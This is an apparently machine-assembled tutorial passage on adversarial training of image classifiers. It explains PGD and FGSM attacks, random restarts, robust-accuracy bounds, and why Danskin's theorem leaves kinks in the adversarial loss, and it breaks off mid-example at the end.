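# Why the adversarial loss is not differentiable everywhere, and why repeated attacks on a model disagree

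## Adversarial training and attacks from random starts

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that its answers hold up when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on one that looks unchanged to a person. Mądry and Kolter show a typical case in their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*. A classifier labels a picture "pig" with 91% confidence. When a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, too faint to see, is added, the label changes to "airliner" with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

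The pattern of pixel changes has to be chosen carefully because random noise fools a model only a small fraction of the time, according to Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from an MIT course. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

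### The training problem

Training needs a loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is large when the model with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of the input x. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training puts the worst case in place of each example's loss:

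$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Here δ is the change to the input and ε is the attack budget, the largest allowed size of δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the central problem for robust deep networks, though they trace the general form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. They write it with an expectation over all possible data. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, use the average over N examples, which is what a training run works on.

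The inner maximisation in the formula is the search for the worst allowed δ with the parameters θ held fixed. Its true value, as a function of θ, is the adversarial loss, and the loss at δ = 0 is the clean loss. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ after the parameters are set, with full knowledge of them, and may choose a different δ for every image. This standard is demanding, but it makes the problem worth solving because a loss that is small at the worst allowed δ is small at every allowed δ.

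The size of δ depends on the norm. Under an L∞ budget, every pixel may change by up to ε at once. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. For a two-pixel image, the allowed changes form a square under L∞ and a disc under L2. In larger images, changes of the same L∞ size can have very different L2 lengths. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, and a common L∞ budget for them is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, while changing only one pixel by 0.3 gives a length of 0.3.

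### Two gradients of one loss

A gradient lists how fast a function rises as each of its inputs increases, and the loss has two. The parameter gradient measures how the loss changes with the parameters θ when the image is fixed, and training moves θ a short way against it. The input gradient measures how the loss changes with the pixels when θ is fixed, and an attacker moves the image along it. Adversarial training follows the input gradient to an altered image, then takes one step in θ using the parameter gradient at that image. A kink in the adversarial loss occurs as θ varies, and the attacker never needs to know how the loss varies with θ.

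### One step and many steps

The attacker's problem would be easy if the loss were a linear function of the image. Write g for the input gradient at x. Close to x, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, and under an L∞ budget the attacker can settle each pixel separately, raising it by ε where its entry in g is positive and lowering it by ε where the entry is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

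$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear across the whole budget, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one once the pixels have moved the full distance. Recomputing the direction along the way can make an attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under an attack that took 20 smaller steps within the same budget.

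That stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly off, since the attacker climbs the loss. The usual L∞ version goes like this:

1. Draw a random starting change δ inside the budget, commonly by picking each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current altered image, x + δ, and move each pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
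3. Project back into the budget: set any change above ε to ε and any change below −ε to −ε. Most implementations also keep the pixel values themselves in their valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, as often as time allows, and keep the best result found for each image.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one formula:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

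FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε from the unaltered image. Settings vary between studies. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on pictures of clothing, evaluated models with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts.

The random start is optional. PGD in its simplest form begins at δ = 0, so a second run on the same model and image repeats the first. With a random start, the draw in step 1 is the only random event, because each later update is determined by the point before it. So if two runs on a deterministic network disagree, it is because they started at different points. The main reason to use a random start is that, according to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, a network trained against attacks from one fixed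 point can end up with a loss that is nearly flat at that point and steep a short distance away. Mądry and colleagues used a random start in training but saw no benefit in restarts within a batch, since each image gets a new start the next time it is used in training.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.30), an L∞ budget of ε = 0.10 and a step size of α = 0.04. Suppose that, with the parameters fixed, the loss depends on the change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) as follows:

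$$L(\delta) = 1 + 2\delta_1 + 100\delta_1^2 - 4\delta_2$$

The clean loss is 1, and the input gradient is (2 + 200δ₁, −4). One PGD step from the random start (0.08, −0.03) looks like this:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +0.08 | −0.03 | 1.92 |
| Input gradient there | +18 | −4 | |
| Change after a signed step of 0.04 | +0.12 | −0.07 | |
| Change after projection | +0.10 | −0.07 | 2.48 |

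The size of the gradient doesn't affect the step length, so 18 and −4 produce steps of equal length. Projection cuts the first pixel's change back to 0.10 and leaves the second pixel's change as it is. A second step takes the change to (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 2.60. The attack stays there because the gradient at that corner points out of the square and projection undoes every further step. The altered image is (0.60, 0.20).

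If the attack starts at (−0.05, 0.02) instead, the gradient is (−8, −4), so the first pixel's change decreases, and after three steps the attack reaches (−0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 2.20. This corner is a local maximum because any small move within the budget lowers the loss. A method that uses only the gradient at its current point therefore cannot find the loss of 2.60 on the other side of the square. The first entry of the gradient changes sign at δ₁ = −0.01, so 45% of uniformly drawn starts end at the worse corner. FGSM from the clean image reaches the better corner in one step, so taking more steps, though usually helpful, does not help from every start.

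A run may not even settle at a local maximum. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, observed that PGD with a fixed step size often jumps back and forth between the same points on the edge of the budget, on either side of the maximum. Once a run returns to a point it has visited before, it repeats the same moves forever. A run can also be too short to cross the budget. In the MNIST setting of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the budget is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts close to one edge cannot reach the other.

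### What an attack can establish

An attack always returns an allowed change, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the adversarial loss, which is the largest loss within the budget, though it can easily be lower. The average loss that a training run reports is therefore a lower bound on the average adversarial loss, which training is supposed to minimise.

The inequality reverses for accuracy: the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Doldo and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images in a data set that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every allowed change. One successful attack is enough to exclude an image from that share, but a failed attack does not prove that the image belongs in it, because the search may have missed a change that would succeed. The measured figure therefore includes all the robust images plus any others on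 which the attack failed.

Suppose the model in the two-pixel example has ten classes and the loss is cross-entropy. A loss of 2.60 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.07. Because this is below one tenth, some other class must have a higher probability, so the model is wrong. At a loss of 2.20, the correct class has a probability of about 0.11 and may still be the most probable. An evaluator who ran the attack only from (−0.05, 0.02) could therefore record the image as robust.

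Restarts bring the measured accuracy closer to the true value because an extra run can expose new weaknesses without hiding those already found. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from one start and 90.4% with 20 restarts. Against a 100-step attack, it scored 91.8% and 89.3%, respectively. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image also raised the attacks' success rate on all four image datasets tested, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

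The "best result" differs slightly between the two measurements. A trainer wants the run with the highest loss, while an evaluator should count an image as misclassified if any run caused the model to misclassify it, which may be a different run. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4 and one other class has 0.6, the model is wrong with a loss of 0.92, but if the correct class has 0.2 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the model is right with a higher loss of 1.61.

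The gap between the bound and the true value varies a lot between models. For one MNIST network, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a gap of more than 22 percentage points between the robust accuracy measured with a form of PGD and with the paper's own attack, under an L2 budget. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Doldo and colleagues find that plain PGD typically comes within 1% of a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. But any attack can miss adversarial examples, so the combination may also overestimate robustness. There is no general rule for how many restarts are enough, and bounding the maximum loss from above requires a different kind of method. The tutorial chapter lists two. Solving the inner maximisation exactly by combinatorial methods is too slow for use in training.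 Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true maximum.

### Two separate questions

Training needs the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters, which means differentiating through a maximisation. Cevher (2024) poses this difficulty to students as a question in *Mathematics of Data*. In practice, training uses the parameter gradient at whatever attack it has found. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. Two separate problems could undermine this practice. First, Liu and colleagues point out that the exact worst-case loss, as a perfect attacker would compute it, can have no gradient at some parameter values. Second, an imperfect search may give a different answer each time, whether or not the exact loss has a gradient.

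The adversarial loss can be non-differentiable without repeated attacks disagreeing about its value, and vice versa. In the two-pixel example, replace the coefficient 2 with a parameter c that training can adjust. At c = 2 there is one best attack and the adversarial loss is differentiable in c, yet 45% of random starts miss that attack. At c = 0 the two corners tie, and practically every start returns the same loss, 2.40. But the adversarial loss as a function of c is 2.4 + 0.1|c|, so its slope jumps from −0.1 to +0.1 at c = 0.

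## When equally good attacks put a kink in the loss

In the two-pixel example, the tie and the kink occur at the same value of c. Danskin's theorem explains why, and it holds for any loss that varies smoothly enough with the parameters. J. M. Danskin developed the result in the 1960s while studying max-min problems with weapons allocation in mind.

### Danskin's theorem

Fix one image and its label. Write L(θ, δ) for the loss after the change δ, φ(θ) for the adversarial loss, and S*(θ) for the set of maximisers at θ. Mądry and colleagues and Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, state the theorem under nearly the same assumptions:

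- The set of allowed changes is compact. For pixel changes this means that the set is bounded and includes its own edge, as the L∞ square and the L2 disc do.
- The loss is continuous, and for every allowed δ it has a gradient with respect to θ.
- That parameter gradient varies continuously as θ and δ change together.

The loss doesn't have to be convex in θ, and it may have many separate peaks in δ. Under these assumptions the adversarial loss has a directional derivative in every direction h, meaning a definite rate of change as θ starts to move that way:

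$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

When a best attack at θ is held fixed, its loss changes at some rate in direction h. The adversarial loss changes at the largest of these rates over all the best attacks.

To prove this, we first bound the slope of φ from below. The adversarial loss φ is never below the loss at any particular attack, and at θ it equals the loss at each of the tied attacks. So when θ moves in a direction h, φ must rise at least as fast as the steepest of those losses. To show that it rises no faster, we take a small step in direction h and let δ′ be a best attack at the new point. Since δ′ was at most equally good before the step, φ has risen by no more than the loss at δ′ has. The set of allowed changes is compact, so along some sequence of shrinking steps the attacks δ′ converge to an allowed change, which is a maximiser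 at θ because the loss is continuous. The parameter gradient is also continuous, so the slopes converge to the slope at that maximiser, which is one of the tied attacks.

### When a tie makes a kink

If there is only one maximiser δ*, the formula reduces to h · ∇L(θ, δ*) for every h, so the adversarial loss has an ordinary gradient, which is the parameter gradient at δ*. Although δ* depends on θ, Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* that the calculation can treat it as a fixed vector. A training program therefore doesn't have to differentiate through the steps of the attack.

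Now suppose that two attacks tie at θ and that their parameter gradients differ. The adversarial loss φ minus the loss at either attack is never negative and equals zero at θ, so it has a minimum there. If φ had a gradient at θ, the gradient of each difference would be zero, and φ would have the same gradient as the loss at each attack. This is impossible because those two gradients differ, so φ has a kink at θ. Along a line through θ in direction h, the slope of φ jumps from the smallest value of h · ∇L among the tied attacks to the largest, so a kink of this kind always bends upward.

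If all the tied attacks have the same parameter gradient, the formula gives φ that gradient and there is no kink. Whether a tie produces a kink can also depend on which parameter changes. In the two-pixel example, training could also adjust the coefficient of δ₂, which was −4. At c = 0 the tied corners are (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, −0.10). The derivative of the loss with respect to c is δ₁, which differs between the corners, so φ has a kink as c passes through 0. The derivative with respect to the other coefficient is δ₂, which is −0.10 at both corners, so changing only that coefficient produces no kink there.

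Papers often state that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the optimum without mentioning ties, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does. But the appendix of *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) points out that Danskin's assumptions do not guarantee that a gradient exists, so in general the theorem gives only directional derivatives. The proof there adapts a related theorem by Milgrom and Segal and explicitly requires the gradient to exist.

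### The smallest example, and subgradients

Cevher uses about the simplest loss that has a kink of this kind:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\theta\delta=|\theta|$$

For positive θ the best attack is δ = 1, and for negative θ it is δ = −1. At θ = 0 all attacks tie, since every δ gives a loss of zero. The derivative of θδ with respect to θ is δ, so the slopes of the tied attacks range from −1 to 1. The largest rate of increase is 1 whether θ moves right or left from zero, which matches the V shape of |θ|.

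By contrast, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the square of max(θx′, 0) as the loss, where the input x′ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. All inputs tie at θ = 0 here too, and the best attack jumps from −1 to 1 as θ increases through zero. But every tied attack has a parameter gradient of zero, and the adversarial loss is θ², which is smooth. An abrupt change in the best attack is therefore not enough to cause a kink either.

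At a kink, a subgradient replaces the missing gradient. For a convex function of one variable, a subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never goes above it. At zero, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |θ|. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for a loss that is convex in the parameters. In that case, the subgradients of φ are the parameter gradients at the maximisers and all weighted averages of those gradients, so finding any one maximiser is enough to get a subgradient. Cao and colleagues rely on this for their training method, and they note that when the best attack is not unique, the theorem guarantees only a subgradient.

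Unlike a nonzero gradient, a subgradient does not always give a direction that lowers the function. At θ = 0, choosing δ = 1 gives a subgradient of 1, but the resulting step to the left raises |θ|. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) shows that a training step based on one optimal attack can raise the adversarial loss too. Subgradients can still be used to test for a minimum, because a convex function has its minimum at θ exactly when zero is one of the subgradients there.

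### A classifier with one parameter

Liu and colleagues sketch a case that is closer to real training, with an input x = 1 and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The clean loss falls towards zero as θ becomes more negative, so ordinary training would push θ down without end. An attacker may replace x by any x′ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Since the loss increases with θx′, the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. Both cases fit in one formula:

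$$\varphi(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

At θ = 0 the loss is log 2 for every input, so all allowed inputs tie. The derivative with respect to θ at an input x′ is x′/(1 + exp(−θx′)), which is x′/2 at θ = 0. The slope of the adversarial loss is therefore (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right, and the jump between them is exactly ε. Liu and colleagues plot the loss for ε = 0.6 and ε = 1.2. Working out the numbers gives:

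| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst input for θ < 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Worst input for θ > 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Slope just left of θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Slope just right of θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Loss at θ = −1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Loss at θ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss at θ = 1 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.31 |

With ε = 0.6, the kink is only a bend in a rising curve. The subgradients at zero run from 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes zero, so a more negative θ still lowers the loss. With ε = 1.2, they run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the kink is the minimum. The best model under that budget has θ = 0 and is a constant classifier, giving each of the two classes a probability of one half whatever the input. Once ε reaches 1, the attacker can set the input to zero, which makes the loss log 2 for every θ, so no model can do better than this constant classifier. Liu and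 colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes.

For deep networks there is no such formula, but Liu and colleagues bound how far the gradient can change between two sets of parameters. They assume that the parameter gradient of the loss changes by at most A per unit of movement in θ and by at most B per unit of change in the input. Comparing the gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ means comparing two parameter settings and also two worst inputs, which can be up to 2ε apart. Adding the two effects gives:

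$$\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_1)-\nabla\varphi(\theta_2)\|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon B$$

The first term vanishes as θ₂ approaches θ₁, while the second stays the same size however close they are. For the one-parameter classifier, the gradient jump at θ = 0 is as large as the second term allows. The parameter gradient there changes by 1/2 per unit of input, and the worst inputs on either side of θ = 0 are 2ε apart, so the gradient jumps by ε. In general, a larger budget allows larger jumps but doesn't guarantee any, because the best attack may move gradually as the parameters change.

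### Kinks from the network, and gradients that are only steep

A jump in the measured gradient can also come from the network itself. Most image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so a ReLU can put a kink in the loss even when the image stays fixed, including during ordinary training on clean images. Freezing the attack and varying only θ distinguishes the two causes. If the jump disappears, the switch between attacks caused it; otherwise, the network did.

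Liu and colleagues handle ReLU networks by adding two constants to their bound, one for sudden changes in the gradient as θ moves and one for sudden changes as the input moves. Neither constant is multiplied by the attack budget ε, but the term for switching attacks still grows in proportion to it. Switching between attacks on a smooth loss can only bend the curve upward, while a ReLU can bend it either way. For example, log(1 + exp(−max(0, θ))) bends downward at θ = 0, where its slope drops from 0 to −1/2.

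A very steep change of gradient can look like a kink without being one. Add a small bonus to the loss in the |θ| example, so that the attacker gains a little by staying away from the ends of the interval:

$$\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\ \theta\delta+s\sqrt{1-\delta^2}=\sqrt{\theta^2+s^2}$$

For any s above zero, there is exactly one best attack at each θ, and it moves continuously from near −1 to near 1 as θ passes zero. With s = 0.001, the slope is −0.995 at θ = −0.01 and 0.995 at θ = 0.01. We can't distinguish this curve from |θ| by measuring the slope only at those two points. We can if we measure closer to zero on both sides, because the difference between the slopes shrinks to zero for this curve but stays at 2 for |θ|. For a training step of length 0.1, the two curves are practically the same.

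### A theorem for losses that already have kinks

ReLUs break the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, since the loss no longer has a parameter gradient everywhere. Liang and colleagues give a version for such losses that uses F. H. Clarke's generalisation of the derivative. An ordinary directional derivative looks at the rate of change starting from θ itself. Clarke's looks at starting points z all around θ and takes the steepest rate that persists as they close in:

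$$f^\circ(\theta;d)=\limsup_{z\to\theta,\ t\downarrow 0}\frac{f(z+td)-f(z)}{t}$$

A vector v is a Clarke subgradient of f at θ if v · d is at most Clarke's directional derivative f°(θ; d) for every direction d. The function f is Clarke regular at θ if its ordinary directional derivative exists and equals f°(θ; d) for every d.

The theorem again needs a compact set of inputs. The loss must be upper semicontinuous in the parameters and the input together, which rules out sudden upward jumps when moving away from a point. Near each point, it must also be Lipschitz in θ, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance θ moves, with the same multiple for every allowed input. The loss must be Clarke regular in θ, and its sets of subgradients must be upper semicontinuous. Then the subgradients of the adversarial loss are again the weighted averages of subgradients taken from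 all the maximisers.

Regularity is the hardest condition to meet, since it holds at upward kinks but fails at downward ones. The ReLU loss above fails it at zero. The ordinary rate of change to the right is −1/2, but Clarke's derivative in that direction is 0 because it also takes into account starting points just to the left of zero, where the curve is flat.

Without regularity, the formula can give subgradients that the adversarial loss doesn't have. For example, with an input x = 0, a budget of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(−max(0, θx′))), the attacker can make θx′ zero or negative for any θ. The adversarial loss is therefore log 2 everywhere, and its only subgradient is zero. But at θ = 0 all inputs tie, and collecting their subgradients would give every number from −1/2 to 1/2, because the individual losses have kinks that the maximum removes. Networks usually combine ReLUs with both positive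 and negative weights, so they can have downward kinks, and the general theorem then doesn't cover them.

Both versions of the theorem also require a true maximiser. Liang and colleagues use the squared loss described earlier to show what can happen without one. At θ = 1 the maximiser is x′ = 1, and the parameter gradient there is 2. At x′ = 0 the input gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack that lands there gets stuck. The parameter gradient is also zero, so training would stop even though the adversarial loss could still fall.

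### Kinks fill no volume, but steps cross them

Mądry and colleagues admit that ReLU and max-pooling units break the theorem's assumptions. (A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values.) They argue that this happens only on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume), so training will never land on it in practice. The same argument can be made for kinks caused by ties. Under Danskin's assumptions the adversarial loss is locally Lipschitz, and by Rademacher's theorem such a function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero.

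Ties can be much more common than kinks. If one corner pixel of an image has no effect on a network's output, attacks that differ only at that pixel give the same loss, so every best attack ties with many others. These ties can persist over a range of parameters, but two attacks that tie throughout an open region of parameter space also have the same gradient there, so they produce no kink. A kink requires a tie that breaks as soon as the parameters move in some direction.

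The objection is right about where training lands, but a kink between two of those points can still stop progress. Suppose we minimise |θ| from θ = 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the first step leads to −0.05, where the gradient is −1, and the next step leads back to 0.05. Training never touches the kink, and every point it visits has one best attack and an exact gradient, yet it makes no progress. The gradient also doesn't shrink as it would near a smooth minimum, so its size doesn't reveal the problem. For this reason PyGRANSO, the optimisation software that Liang and colleagues adapt for attacks, checks whether some weighted combination of recent gradients is close to zero. In the |θ| example, the average of the last two gradients is exactly zero.

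The one-parameter classifier with ε = 1.2 shows how much less a gradient step can reduce the loss when the worst input switches. At θ = 0.05 the worst input is 2.2, the loss is 0.750 and the gradient is 1.16. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes θ to −0.066. If the loss were linear in θ, it would fall by 0.135, and with the input held at 2.2 it would fall by 0.127. The adversarial loss falls by only 0.050, because the worst input becomes −0.2 once θ is below zero.

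How close is close enough to matter? Suppose that the leading attack is ahead of a rival by a small loss gap, and that a step in some direction lowers the leader's loss faster than the rival's. They draw level after a distance of roughly

$$\text{distance to the switch}\approx\frac{\text{gap in loss}}{\text{difference in slope}}$$

In the example, the gap at θ = 0.05 is 0.0615 and the slopes differ by 1.26. Dividing the gap by the slope difference gives an estimated distance to the kink of 0.049, very near the true distance of 0.05. A step toward the kink that is longer than this distance crosses it. The parameters from which a step can cross form a band around the kink, and this band has volume even though the kink itself has none. For |θ| and a learning rate of 0.1, the band covers every θ between −0.1 and 0.1.

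The measure-zero argument also relies on the kinks having no effect on where training goes. With ε = 1.2 the minimum is at the kink, so training moves towards it. More generally, lowering the loss at the best attack tends to bring it closer to the loss at the next-best one, which moves the model towards a tie.

When the adversarial loss is averaged over N training images, a kink in one image's loss causes a gradient jump only 1/N as large in the average. Many small kinks spread across parameter space can act much like ordinary curvature. But they can't cancel one another if the underlying loss is smooth, because then they all bend upward.

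## What it means for the attacker to have no preferred direction

Averaging the loss over many images weakens a kink only when different images have their kinks at different parameter values. In a linear classifier, every image has its kinks at the same parameter values, so the jump in the average gradient doesn't shrink as the data set grows. Linear classifiers also have a formula for the best attack, which shows exactly when the attacker has no preferred direction.

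### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has one weight per pixel. The clean margin is yθ·x, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) falls as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the smallest margin within the budget.

A change δ adds yθ·δ to the margin. Under an L2 budget, the most damaging change moves the image the full distance ε directly against yθ. Under an L∞ budget, the most damaging change is the FGSM step. The worst-case margins are then

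$$\text{L2 budget:}\quad \delta=-y\varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2},\qquad \text{margin}=y\,\theta\cdot x-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$$

$$\text{L∞ budget:}\quad \delta=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta),\qquad \text{margin}=y\,\theta\cdot x-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$$

where the L1 norm ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, derive both attacks for the logistic loss. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) obtains the L∞ attack for any loss that never rises with the margin.

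The kinks in the loss come from the norms. The L2 norm, which applies to L2 attacks, has a gradient everywhere except at θ = 0, where the output no longer depends on the image and all attacks tie. The L1 norm, which applies to L∞ attacks, has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, however large the others are. The attacker then has no preference about that weight's pixel, so attacks that differ only there tie until the weight becomes nonzero.

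Two nearly identical classifiers show the difference. With y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the best attacks are:

| | θ = (1, 0.01) | θ = (1, −0.01) | Change in second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget | (−0.1, −0.001) | (−0.1, 0.001) | 0.002 |
| L∞ budget | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 |

For the image x = (0.5, 0.3), the worst-case margin at θ = (1, 0) is 0.4 under either budget. At that θ, the slope of the adversarial loss with respect to the second weight is −0.12 under L2, but under L∞ it jumps from −0.16 to −0.08.

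Kanai and colleagues turn this into bounds. If θ has a length of at least θ_min, the L2 attack moves by at most ε/θ_min for each unit that θ moves. The two classifiers in the table are 0.02 apart and have lengths just above 1, so their L2 attacks can differ by at most 0.002, and they differ by almost exactly that much. With A and B as in the bound of Liu and colleagues, the gradient of the adversarial loss then changes by at most A + εB/θ_min per unit of movement in θ. This bound no longer has the constant term 2εB, which allowed for a jump. Under L∞, the attack doesn't move until a weight changes sign. Between sign changes the bound is A, the same as for the clean loss, and all the extra change in the gradient happens at the kinks. Only the gradient jumps at these points, although Kanai and colleagues describe the loss itself as "not continuous" there.

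The L2 kink at θ = 0 is easy to avoid. The loss there is log 2 for every image, so if training starts with an average adversarial loss below log 2 and never raises it, θ cannot reach zero.

### The small-budget approximation for networks

A network has no such formula, but for a smooth loss and a small budget, the linear approximation behind FGSM gives one. If g is the input gradient at the clean image, the adversarial loss is approximately

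$$\varphi(\theta)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

where the dual norm ‖g‖∗ is the largest value of g·δ over all changes δ of size 1. It is the L2 norm of g for an L2 budget and the L1 norm for an L∞ budget. A proof in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the error shrinks faster than ε. (The formula there has ε/2 because it averages the clean loss and the attacked loss.)

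Under L2, this approximation has a kink where g passes through zero as the parameters change. Under L∞, it has a kink where any single entry of g changes sign. In the one-parameter classifier of Liu and colleagues, g is θ/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of ε|g| therefore jumps from −ε/2 to ε/2 at θ = 0, a jump of ε that matches the exact calculation.

The approximation can still be badly wrong about the size of the loss. In the two-pixel example with c = 2, it gives 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 1.6, while the true adversarial loss is 2.60, because it omits the term 100δ₁², which adds 1.0. It can also fail for a linear classifier, because the logistic loss is curved. Suppose the clean margin is 10 and the attacker can lower it by 12. The approximation gives a loss of about 0.0006, but the true margin under attack is −2 and the loss is 2.13. The input gradient is tiny because the classifier is confident, but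 its direction is exactly right, so a small gradient doesn't mean that the attacker has no preferred direction.

More generally, suppose the input gradient changes by at most C per unit of L2 distance. The error of the approximation is then at most Cε²/2. This bound is small compared with ε‖g‖ only if ‖g‖ is much larger than Cε/2, which fails for any fixed budget ε as the gradient approaches zero. The approximation is therefore least reliable where it predicts a kink under L2.

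### A zero gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient

Three losses for a single pixel with a budget of 0.1 show what can happen when the input gradient at the clean image is zero. In all three, that gradient equals the parameter a, so the relevant case is a = 0.

| Loss as a function of δ | Best attack at a = 0 | Kink in the adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| aδ + δ² | −0.1 and 0.1 | at a = 0 |
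| aδ + δ² + δ³ | 0.1 only | at a = −0.01 |
| aδ − δ² | 0 only | none |

The loss aδ + δ² behaves as the approximation predicts. Adding δ³ makes the positive attack better at a = 0, with a loss of 0.011 against 0.009, so there is one best attack even though the gradient is zero. The tie and the kink move to a = −0.01, where both attacks give a loss of 0.010, but the approximation still places them at a = 0.

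When the loss is aδ − δ², the maximum lies inside the budget if a is between −0.2 and 0.2. The best attack is then δ = a/2, which changes gradually with a, and the adversarial loss is a²/4. The approximation gives 0.1|a|, which has a kink at a = 0 that the actual adversarial loss does not have. Kanai and colleagues prove a related result for networks, provided the loss curves downward in every input direction at the maximum.

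One of Kanai and colleagues' examples doesn't quite meet that condition. The model applies swish, a smooth activation function equal to z/(1 + exp(−z)), to θ·x′ and then takes the logistic loss. The clean input is (−1, 1) and the L∞ budget is 0.6. They observe a smooth adversarial loss where θ₁ > 1 and θ₂ < −1, and attribute it to a maximum inside the budget. But the loss depends on the two pixels only through θ·x′, and swish has its lowest value, about −0.28, at z = −1.28. At θ = (1.2, −1.2), for instance, every allowed input with θ·x′ = −1.28 gives the same largest loss, so the best attacks fill a line segment. The loss is flat in θ·x′ at all these inputs, so their parameter gradients are all zero and, by Danskin's theorem, the tie creates no kink.

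A tie can also occur when the clean image has a strong gradient. Suppose the loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class, and a linear classifier has two wrong classes:

- Class A trails the correct class by 1.0. Its weights minus those of the correct class are (3, 4), a vector of length 5.
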